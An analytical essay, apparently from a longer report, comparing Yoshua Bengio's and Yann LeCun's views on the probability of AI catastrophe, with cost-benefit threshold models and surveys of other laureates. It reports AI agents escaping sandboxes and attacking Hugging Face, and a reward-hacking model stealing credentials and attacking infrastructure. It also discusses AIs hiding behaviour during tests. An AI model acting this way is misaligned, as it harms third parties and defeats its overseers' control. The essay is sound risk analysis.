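Bengio doesn't appear to have repeated the 20% figure or given a new personal percentage since July 2023, though he gives so many interviews that it is hard to be sure. Manifold's market on his next figure was still open in September 2025, but this is only weak evidence because the rules exclude any range wider than 15 percentage points. The market would have stayed open even if he had said "somewhere between 5% and 50%".

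Bengio doesn't seem to have explained why he stopped giving a figure, or said that he decided to stop. The nearest thing to an explanation is in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, for which the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed him in autumn 2023. When Lovely asked about critics who call the risk speculative, Bengio said that humanity has never disappeared before, so there are no statistics to draw on. He added that climate scientists can run simulations, but he can't simulate human behaviour and future research, so "it's hard to be quantitative about these things". He had given ABC a number only a few months earlier, so he evidently didn't think this difficulty ruled out a rough estimate.

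His later statements mostly describe the danger in words or give a level of risk he would not accept. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of democracy, was "not acceptable", according to Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We're Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*. Fortune (2025) reported from the same interview that he expected major risks within five to ten years. The interview circulated again in May 2026, when Fortune republished it, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Readers may therefore have mistaken it for a new statement.

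Before the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He has also described the present course as "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He probably meant this only as a figure of speech, though one bullet in six chambers would be a 17% risk, close to his old estimate.

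In an interview recorded in April 2026 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably now a more likely outcome than people losing control of AI. He had changed his mind partly because of his own research at LawZero, where he is designing a "Scientist AI" that would estimate what is true instead of imitating people or trying to please them. He believes he can prove mathematically that such a system would be extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord, but no such proof could stop somebody from using it to oppress people or from removing its safeguards.

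If Bengio redid his four-part estimate, he might therefore lower PC and raise PB. These changes could cancel out, or his overall figure could rise or fall a lot. Writers who cite 20% should give its date and not present it as his current view.

Bengio's worry did not ease over the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from their restrictions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*, he told CTV News in September that companies were now building AIs with goals that go against their developers' intentions, and that these AIs could escape. He warned that the harms could extend to human extinction but thought people could still prevent them.

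In a blog post of 11 September, Bengio wrote that AI systems already had the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026). He added that companies' efforts to correct bad behaviour might only reward the AIs that cheat without getting caught. The article gave Hinton's 10% figure but no percentage for Bengio. In November, CBS News quoted another of his warnings in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, also without a number.

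Other researchers' opinions may also have made Bengio cautious. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asked how rational colleagues who share the same values could disagree so strongly about the danger, and called for more humility. Their disagreement would be a sensible reason not to insist on 20%, but he hasn't said it is his reason.

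### The threshold argument

In the 2023 ABC interview where he gave his 20% estimate, Bengio also used a threshold argument: a risk this grave demands action once its probability exceeds some small value, so nobody needs an exact figure. He said that even a 0.1% chance of doom would worry him enough to devote the rest of his life to preventing it. By 2025 he was using 1%. The two numbers are consistent because he was talking about his own career in 2023 and about what society should tolerate in 2025. Devoting one scientist's career to the problem is a much smaller sacrifice than changing how the world develops AI, so a smaller risk can justify it.

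The threshold depends on the cost of acting. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of some measure against it, and *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face the remaining risk, so their expected loss is *C* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The measure is worthwhile when

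*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Using that as the loss per person, consider a safety rule that costs $1,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1,000 / (0.1 × 10,000,000), or 0.1%. Someone who thinks the probability is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% should therefore both support the rule, without having to settle their disagreement first.

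But if the measure costs $100,000 per person and still removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%. Someone who accepts Bengio's 20% should then support the measure, and someone who thinks the risk is 1% should not. What to do about a 1% risk therefore depends on how much a measure costs and how much of the risk it removes, so calling the risk "not acceptable" doesn't settle the question.

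Bengio told Lovely that regulation would act as an insurance policy, and that people wouldn't regret it even if the danger turned out not to be real. A homeowner buys fire insurance without knowing the exact chance of a fire, but she wouldn't pay half the value of the house for it unless she thought a fire was quite likely.

### Objections to it

The most obvious objection is that Bengio still needs a lower bound on the probability. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million is below both of the thresholds above. To persuade that person, Bengio must argue that the risk is at least 0.1%, and he has no more data for that than for 20%. In a related point published on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's website, a correspondent of his argued that people in policy discussions care about p(doom) because those with higher figures are willing to make larger trade-offs to reduce the risk. They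 still need a rough estimate, although the threshold argument means it doesn't have to be exact.

They also need an estimate of *r*, the share of the risk that a measure removes, and nobody has measured it for a system of audits or a slowdown. *r* could even be negative if, for example, careful developers slowed down and reckless ones took the lead. The slowdown would then make a catastrophe more likely, and no value of *p* could justify it.

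A measure can also create a new danger of its own. In the FAQ, an imaginary sceptic warns that fear of extinction could bring authoritarian governments that watch every keyboard. If a measure adds a probability *q* of some equally bad catastrophe, the condition becomes

*p* > (*C* / *L* + *q*) / *r*.

With *r* at 10% and *q* at only 0.1%, the original risk must exceed 1% before the measure is worthwhile, even if it costs nothing. Bengio replied to the sceptic that reducing the risk from AI requires protecting democracy. The problem has since become more pressing for him, because he now thinks concentrated power is probably the more likely catastrophe. Central control of the most powerful AI might make an accident less likely but a dictatorship more likely. This is why he told Wiblin he wants a coalition of countries in charge rather than one company or government.

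The argument also justifies too much if *any* probability above zero is enough, because a project then has to reduce the risk only slightly to be worth funding. LawZero, for example, has raised about $35 million from philanthropists, according to Wiblin. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of some 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $34 trillion. LawZero's money is therefore well spent if it removes about one millionth of that risk.

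That is a good reason to fund LawZero, and Bengio reasoned this way when he told Wiblin that it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success. But backers of many other projects could also claim to remove a millionth of the risk, including projects that work against each other. One group could ask for money to slow AI down, and another for money to speed it up so that it can stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Both could cite a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss, so donors would have to compare the probabilities to choose between them, and the threshold argument was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

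Bengio relies on more than a nonzero probability of catastrophe. In the FAQ he wrote that many experts believe the chance of such enormous harm is "far from negligible". He also distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain", arguing that if a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should investigate the details rather than dismiss the scenario. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of a precise probability as a reason to ignore the danger.

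A lower bound is also easier to defend than an exact figure. With the starting values for A, B and C, a person must be more than 97.5% confident in humanity's defences to put the risk below 1%, and more than 99.75% confident to put it below 0.1%. Few people can justify that much confidence in defences against something that doesn't exist yet.

However, a sceptic can reach a low estimate without relying only on the defences. He could think there is a 10% chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years, a 10% chance that somebody then misuses it or makes it misaligned, and a 10% chance that the defences fail. None of these opinions is extreme, but together they give a risk of 0.1%. Bengio has to answer him by arguing about how likely each step is, and appealing to the size of the loss won't help.

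Some measures would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Bengio points out that audits, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities would also help against discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. If those benefits cover the costs, *C* is zero or less, and any reduction in the risk of catastrophe is an additional benefit. The threshold argument works well for these measures, but supporters of an expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI development, need a probability high enough to justify it.

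### How much the size of the risk matters

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue with AI that might bring rapid growth but might also kill everyone. The calculations below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a small probability of extinction. Jones values a year of an American's life at around $250,000, or about six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is better to continue. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, so it is better to stop immediately. The loss equals the gain at a risk of about 1.7% a year.

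How long society should continue at a 1% risk depends on how much people value additional wealth. As they get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, so at some point the risk is no longer worth taking. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, which economists call log utility, that point comes after 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer and would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. Economists use γ for how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and log utility means γ = 1. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

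Jones says these yearly risks are "completely made up", so his results can't show whether to stop AI. But they show that two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because one puts the risk at 1% a year and the other at 2%.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the technology. Jones calculates the highest risk that would be worth taking:

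| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people can get only so much wellbeing from consumption. Medical progress raises it a great deal, because if AI cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, people can weigh the lives it saves directly against the lives it puts at risk. Jones (2025) makes this point in his slides, writing that each person dies either of cancer or of AI and only the total risk matters.

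With γ = 2, 10% growth and no medical benefit, a risk of 4% is just low enough to accept, while Bengio's 20% is about four times the acceptable limit. If AI also halves the death rate, both risks are low enough to accept. In the four-part scheme, the difference between 4% and 20% came entirely from how much confidence people had in the defences.

A risk of 1% is lower than every value in the table, so by these calculations Bengio is wrong to call it unacceptable. Jones does find one case that supports him, in which society gives more weight to the distant future and AI doesn't help people live longer. The highest acceptable risk for γ = 3 and infinite consumption then falls to 0.9%, and it approaches zero as the weight on the future grows. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to more than 90%, because all the future generations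 would live longer too.

Bengio could reasonably object that Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that accounting for this would lower the acceptable risks. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which is closer to what Bengio wants than giving up AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, halving a 1% risk is worth $50,000 to each person, which is more than the average American consumes in a year. A delay that halved the risk could be worthwhile even for someone who would accept the full 1% if it could not be reduced.

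In his 2025 paper, Jones turned to the cost of reducing the risk. He estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the same value of life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. Jones concludes that if the danger comes over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases he examines, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even without counting future generations. He told Dave Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

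The result of the threshold formula depends heavily on the probability here. With GDP per person rounded up to $100,000, spending 1% of it for 20 years costs each person $20,000, or 0.2% of $10 million. At Bengio's 20%, the spending is worthwhile if it removes more than 1% of the risk. At 1%, it has to remove more than a fifth of the risk. At 0.1%, it isn't worthwhile even if it removes all the risk, unless the loss includes future generations or extinction counts as worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Bengio could still sensibly devote his own career to the problem at 0.1%, as he said he would, because that takes far fewer resources.

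## Yann LeCun's case against the risk and the warnings

LeCun accepts that machines will one day be smarter than people, but he thinks the chance that they will wipe out humanity is close to zero. He appears never to have given a percentage. The "below 0.01%" often attributed to him is derived from his comparison of the risk with that of an asteroid strike. He also argues that the warnings do harm.

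### What he has said since 2023

On Twitter in spring 2023, LeCun wrote that until somebody had a "semi credible design" for a superintelligent system, people were "discussing the sex of angels", a French expression for a pointless debate. He added that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them.

At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He seems to have used the phrase more than once, because AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) credits it to MIT Technology Review. That month he also argued against the risk in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would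 become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

Fortune published LeCun's best-known statement of 2026 on 1 October, under a headline saying that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, Forlini uses those two words about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, and writes that he isn't worried "at all" about extinction. The two phrases mean much the same thing, but "zero concerns" refers to extinction only in the headline.

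On 12 October LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026).

### How an asteroid became 0.01%

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, puts LeCun almost at the bottom of its *List of p(doom) values*, just above the yearly risk of a shark attack, with the note "less likely than an asteroid". A widely read online table gives his figure as below 0.01%, but cites an April 2024 TechRadar article about another researcher's prediction of doom rather than anything LeCun wrote. It is unclear where he first made the asteroid comparison or who turned it into a percentage.

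Whoever turned LeCun's asteroid comparison into a figure of 0.01% had to choose the asteroid's size and a period, because LeCun specified neither. An impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any given century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%, which is a hundredth of that figure. Smaller asteroids, which could wreck a civilisation without killing everybody, hit more often. LeCun's remark therefore can't be converted into a particular percentage.

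In September 2026, Axios quoted a much weaker comparison, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 5% could say the same and mean 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the asteroid figure. Both comparisons may be sincere, but they don't establish a single estimate.

LeCun does not seem to have called such probabilities meaningless, although writers often summarise his view that way. The closest examples appear to be his remark about angels and Axios's paraphrase that any guess is a wild one. He has also used probabilities himself. In a Facebook discussion in spring 2023, he said he thought that neither Hinton nor Bengio believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". A few months later, Bengio gave ABC an estimate of 20%.

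Calling an AI catastrophe "less likely than an asteroid" is also a claim about probability, because it sets an upper limit. People can often rank two risks without measuring either. For example, most would say, correctly, that they are more likely to catch a cold this year than to break a leg. But a claim that one event is less likely than another still needs reasons, and the rarer the second event is, the stronger those reasons have to be.

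### Language models as an "off-ramp"

LeCun admitted in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, that LLMs had surprised him by working so well. But he said that nobody would reach human intelligence by making them bigger and training them on more data. He called them "an off-ramp" on the highway towards intelligent machines. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that they lacked lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and weren't as smart as a house cat. He thought their fluency misled people, who are used to articulate speakers being intelligent.

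If LeCun is right, the risk is small for as long as companies depend on LLMs. But it could grow. He said in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build the kind of system he expects to replace LLMs. The danger that Hinton and Bengio describe would then come later, from a different kind of machine, which AMI Labs might build.

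The capabilities of AI systems by 2026 count against part of his 2024 list. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026) reports that AI is solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades and has helped scientists design new viruses. Some companies also let agents contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. It is hard to see how systems without any reasoning or planning could do these things. LeCun has partly allowed for this, saying in Seoul that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development.

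That exception is large because AI itself consists of mathematics and software. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes the worry that AI systems will speed up the development of more capable ones. Even if LLMs can never become superintelligent, they might help researchers find a design that can.

His doubt about the physical world is better founded. A computer can easily check a proof or run a program, so a system can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from the results. It is harder to check whether a plan will work in a factory or a hospital, and solving an old problem in mathematics doesn't show that a system would cope there. Axios also notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control.

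### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun told TIME that Hinton had concluded a more intelligent entity would want to take over the world. "And I think that's just wrong," he said. He argues that the people who want to be leaders are mostly not the most intelligent ones. He says evolution produced the desire to dominate in social species that live in hierarchies, and that orangutans, which are clever but solitary, have no such desire. He thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines.

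This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence leads to ambition. But the system Hinton fears would remove people because they were in its way, even if it didn't enjoy power or want it for its own sake.

The orangutan is an awkward example for LeCun. Orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people cleared their forests for timber and farmland. People didn't need a desire to dominate orangutans to do this, since they were cleverer and wanted the land for something else.

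LeCun could answer that an AI will have only the goals that people give it. He wrote on Twitter that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over, and that people will obviously design them not to. This would be reassuring if developers could reliably choose a system's goals, so the argument depends on his proposal for controlling those goals.

LeCun's argument also leaves out people who want to dominate others and would use an obedient AI to do it, which Bengio now thinks is probably the more likely catastrophe. LeCun told TIME that open-source models had not been used on a massive scale for disinformation, cyberattacks or designing deadly pathogens, although anybody had been able to download and modify them for several years. This is evidence about those models, but it can't show much about more capable ones. He also compared AI with the printing press, which helped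 people with bad intentions but did far more good, and conceded to TIME that people who believe the risk is existential wouldn't accept such a trade-off.

### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun thinks engineers can make advanced AI safe by building in objectives that it has to obey. The system would then be unable, "by construction," to produce an output that breaks its guardrails while it carries out a task.

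A simplified version shows how this would work. Suppose the system is choosing a plan *a*. It predicts what the plan would lead to and works out a cost *f*(*a*), which is lower the better the plan does the task. It also works out a score *g*ᵢ(*a*) for each guardrail *i*, where anything above zero is a violation. It then chooses

the plan *a* with the lowest *f*(*a*), subject to *g*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ 0 for every *i*.

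The system can't choose a forbidden plan, however well that plan would do the task. Ordinary LLM training doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes bad answers less likely.

However, the guarantee covers only what the system predicts, and its predictions may be wrong, so a plan could pass every check and still injure people. The guardrails also have to express what people really want. If a rule against harming people counts reported injuries, a system could satisfy it by preventing people from reporting any.

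LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails isn't as difficult as people make out, because it resembles designing laws for people. But people break laws and find loopholes in them, and legislators, police and courts respond. They can usually keep up because the people they are dealing with are about as intelligent as they are, whereas a superintelligent system would be more intelligent.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is much less confident than LeCun. He wrote in September 2026 that researchers didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it act as people intend, and weren't clearly on track to find one. He also said that the risk from today's models was low. The Financial Express article describes an Anthropic experiment on a model that had trained in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system. In later tests, the model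 broke out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, then stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task.

Such results show that current training can produce dangerous behaviour, but not that LeCun's design would fail, because nobody has built a highly capable system that works that way. In Seoul he also defended LLMs, saying that developers can fine-tune them to avoid dangerous answers. Fine-tuning is a much weaker safeguard than a built-in limit, and Hinton's comparison with painting over rust applies to it.

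Bengio's Scientist AI and LeCun's proposal are both attempts to make AI safe through its design instead of correcting its behaviour afterwards. Neither design could stop someone else from building a machine without the safeguards.

### Turbojets and designs that don't exist yet

In Paris, LeCun compared asking how to make AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets didn't exist yet, but engineers later made them extremely reliable. He told TIME that people can easily imagine hundreds of ways for an engine to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Engineers haven't begun that work for superintelligence because nobody has a good design for such a system.

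Unlike LeCun's other arguments, his turbojet comparison supports the conclusion that nobody can estimate the risk yet. It counts equally against Bengio's 20% and LeCun's own "less likely than an asteroid". An engineer in 1930 couldn't have calculated the accident rate of turbojets, so he would have had no grounds for promising that it would be tiny.

LeCun moves from calling the risk "unknown" to calling it "small" by adding that turbojets turned out well. But he chose that example already knowing that the technology had succeeded. TIME added an editor's note to the interview, pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made aviation safe. Hinton would reply that people can't learn from an AI takeover in this way, because they wouldn't get a second chance.

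LeCun expects people to learn from failures much smaller than a catastrophe. TechSpot reported in 2023 that he thinks AI will progress step by step, perhaps starting with a system as capable as a rat's brain. He said people could turn that system off and wouldn't build anything they had found to be unsafe. He repeated in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear.

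Gradual progress would help a lot, because people could test each system before they built a stronger one. Bengio most fears the opposite, a discovery that puts one system far ahead of the rest. But people also have to recognise the danger, which would be harder if a system hid its behaviour during tests. They then have to stop, and companies may not want to. Axios describes pressure from investors and from competitors, including Chinese ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, fears that a company won't slow down if a rival might carry on.

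Bengio's four-part scheme shows how much each of LeCun's arguments could reduce the risk. The table starts from the values that give a 20% risk. The other values are illustrative, since LeCun hasn't given any.

| Argument, if correct | Change to the scheme | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| LLMs won't lead to superhuman AI | PA falls to 1% | 0.4% |
| AI won't want to dominate, and its guardrails will hold | PC falls to 0% | 12.5% |
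| People will notice the danger and stop in time | PD rises to 99% | 0.4% |
| All of the above | All three changes | 0.005% |
| All of the above, but superhuman AI is certain to arrive eventually | PA is 100% instead of 1% | 0.5%, with no time limit |
| Nobody can assess a design that doesn't exist | No values to put in | No estimate |

LeCun can reach a figure below 0.01% for the next ten years only if he is right and nearly certain about several separate things. Over a longer period, the argument about LLMs no longer lowers his estimate, because he expects machines to outsmart people eventually. The remaining risk is 0.5%, fifty times the figure attributed to him in lists, and it comes from deliberate misuse. To reduce it to 0.01%, he would have to put the chance of anybody attempting such misuse at 1% instead of 50%. He could fairly object that Bengio's scheme counts some catastrophes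 that people would survive, so his estimate for extinction alone could be lower.

### Rogue agents as bad engineering

LeCun sees the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a failure of human oversight and system design. He told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" because the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

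Much of LeCun's argument is fair. A properly isolated test environment would have stopped the attack, and the attack did not require agents that hate people or want power. Like LeCun, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible. But Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that Bessent concludes companies must answer for what happened, while LeCun concludes that there is nothing to fear.

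"What they've been asked to do" can refer to the agents' goal or to the steps they take to reach it. The agents were trying to complete a test OpenAI had given them, but that doesn't mean anyone had asked them to break into another company. As the Los Angeles Times explains, people set an AI's goals, but the AI may make dangerous or illegal decisions while pursuing them. This is what Bengio means by misalignment, so LeCun's description of the agents fits Bengio's fear rather well.

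LeCun's explanation also weakens one of his own arguments. In 2023 he said experts could be trusted to keep AI safe. In 2026 he said companies building the most advanced systems had made elementary mistakes in containing them. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher shares his low opinion of the companies' cybersecurity but considers it one of the main reasons AI may cause great harm. If developers can't contain today's agents, that is a reason to expect trouble with more capable ones. LeCun can still say that competent engineers would do better, but he can't assume they will be in charge.

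The incidents show much less about extinction. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* discusses how an AI would get from hacking computers to spreading a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, says that making such a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that any mistake makes the whole process fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied that a much smarter AI could trick a person into building the virus and releasing it. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show which of them is right.

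### Fear and effective altruism

LeCun also argues that the warnings themselves do harm. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in May, he called them "extremely destructive". He said that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He told Forlini that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, harm the public and their own industry when they say AI could kill everyone, and he called such statements the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

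Researchers could check how many students the warnings have distressed, and people who issue warnings should care about the answer. But students' distress doesn't show whether the warnings are true. A doctor with good grounds for a serious diagnosis shouldn't hide it because it will upset the patient, though she shouldn't announce it without those grounds. If LeCun is right about the risk, the warnings frighten people for nothing, but if he is wrong, his reassurance could lead people to neglect a danger they might have prevented.

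LeCun blames much of the alarm on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to Perfil, it started in Oxford by calculating how many malaria nets each dollar could buy and later turned to the dangers of AI. LeCun calls the movement "super toxic" and thinks paranoia leads its followers at AI companies to make poor decisions. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and "totally into" the movement, noting that Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities aligned with it. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist.

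Shared beliefs can distort a group's judgement, especially if members mostly talk to each other, which is a reason to count ten effective altruists with the same opinion as fewer than ten independent witnesses. But even a complete account of how Amodei formed his beliefs wouldn't show that they were false. Forlini mentions that some AI safety staff have sought counselling because they fear their work could cause serious harm. Their distress could come from irrational fears, as LeCun suggests, or from a reasonable belief that the danger is real.

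### Regulatory capture

LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than extinction, according to El Destape. Regulatory capture happens when companies influence their industry's rules to protect themselves from competitors. According to Perfil, this could happen with AI if companies spread panic and ask Congress to act, and the resulting laws crush small start-ups and open-source projects.

The mechanism is plausible, because complying with a rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in revenue, but all the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule even if it didn't improve safety.

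A regulator could avoid much of this by auditing only the developers of the most powerful systems. Some proposed rules would burden the leading companies. Fortune reports that Bengio wants independent third parties to examine AI companies' safety methods, which a company hoping to write its own rules would be unlikely to want. Regulatory capture also can't explain why Hinton, who no longer works for any company, wants governments to check chatbots before release.

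Despite their public quarrel, LeCun and Bengio both fear that a small group could end up controlling AI. LeCun wants developers to publish their models openly so that nobody has a monopoly, but Bengio worries about who else could then use the models and would prefer a coalition of countries to be in charge.

### Commercial interests on both sides

LeCun told people in May not to listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he called their warnings terrible marketing, and Perfil reports that he described Amodei as both honest and deluded. These charges don't quite contradict each other, since a warning can impress investors and alarm customers, and a person can sincerely believe something that also suits his business. But if Amodei is honest, his vested interest can't fully explain his warnings.

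Critics have also accused LeCun of having a commercial interest in his position. He was working for Meta when he dismissed the risk in 2024, and PC Gamer said in a headline that this was the attitude to expect from a company with "so much skin in the AI game". Meta was giving away its models, so strict rules on open-source AI would have hurt it. LeCun admitted to TIME that working there influenced his opinion "to some extent". He now runs a company that competes with the developers of LLMs.

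Bengio has an interest too, because LawZero relies on donors who take the danger seriously. Anthropic sells AI and presents itself as the careful company, so Amodei may gain from warnings that make his products look powerful and his company look responsible.

Bengio and LeCun each seem to have founded an organisation because of his beliefs, rather than adopted the beliefs to serve its interests. Bengio gave his 20% estimate in 2023, before he founded LawZero. LeCun was already calling LLMs an "off-ramp" while Meta was investing heavily in them, and he kept that opinion after he left. Their interests may still make it harder for either man to change his mind, because LeCun would have to tell investors, and Bengio donors, that he had been wrong.

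## Other laureates, joint statements and surveys of researchers

Four other Turing Award winners whose work bears on AI don't seem to have put a percentage on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the best-known warning that Hinton and Bengio have signed doesn't contain one. In surveys that ask AI researchers for a number, the typical answer is 5% or 10%, but the answers vary about as widely as the opinions of the three deep learning laureates.

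### Sutton, Barto, Pearl and Yao

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Barto signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, according to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His signature shows that he takes the possibility of extinction seriously, but not how likely he thinks it is.

Sutton has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity, and that people should prepare for this instead of fearing it. His view is hard to turn into a p(doom). His probability might be very high, since a permanent takeover by machines would count as an existential catastrophe. But it might be very low if "doom" has to be bad, because he doesn't think the succession must be.

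Andrew Yao won the award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. In 2024 he co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in the journal *Science*, with Hinton, Bengio and others. Judea Pearl won in 2011 for methods that let computers reason about probability and about cause and effect. He doesn't appear to have published a probability of an AI catastrophe.

None of the four is in the widely read online table that gives LeCun's figure as below 0.01%. This is only weak evidence that they have never given a number, because the table's editors may have missed an interview. The lack of a number also doesn't suggest that they all think the risk is low, since Barto and Yao have both signed warnings about it.

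### How the joint warnings describe the risk

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were comparing the priority of these risks rather than their probability, so someone could think that AI is much less likely than a pandemic to cause a disaster and still give both the same priority, because humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far.

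The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the short statement was meant to make this easier. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree with it.

Many of the signatories could not have signed the statement if it had included a percentage, because their own estimates differed widely. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects several of these estimates. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave roughly 20% for the chance that AI would kill her before 2100. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said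 "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

The *Science* paper is longer and more specific. It lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the risks and warns that unchecked development could end in human extinction. It doesn't estimate how likely this is, but it calls for technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Readers would need at least a rough probability to judge whether that is too much, for the same reason that Bengio's threshold argument requires one.

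The 2026 International AI Safety Report doesn't appear to give a probability of catastrophe either. It judges that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, but that is a claim about what AI can do now, which researchers can test.

In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in signing a paper about an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress that might follow once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Someone can expect an explosion and also expect it to go well, so the probability of an explosion is not a p(doom).

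### Asking thousands of researchers for a number

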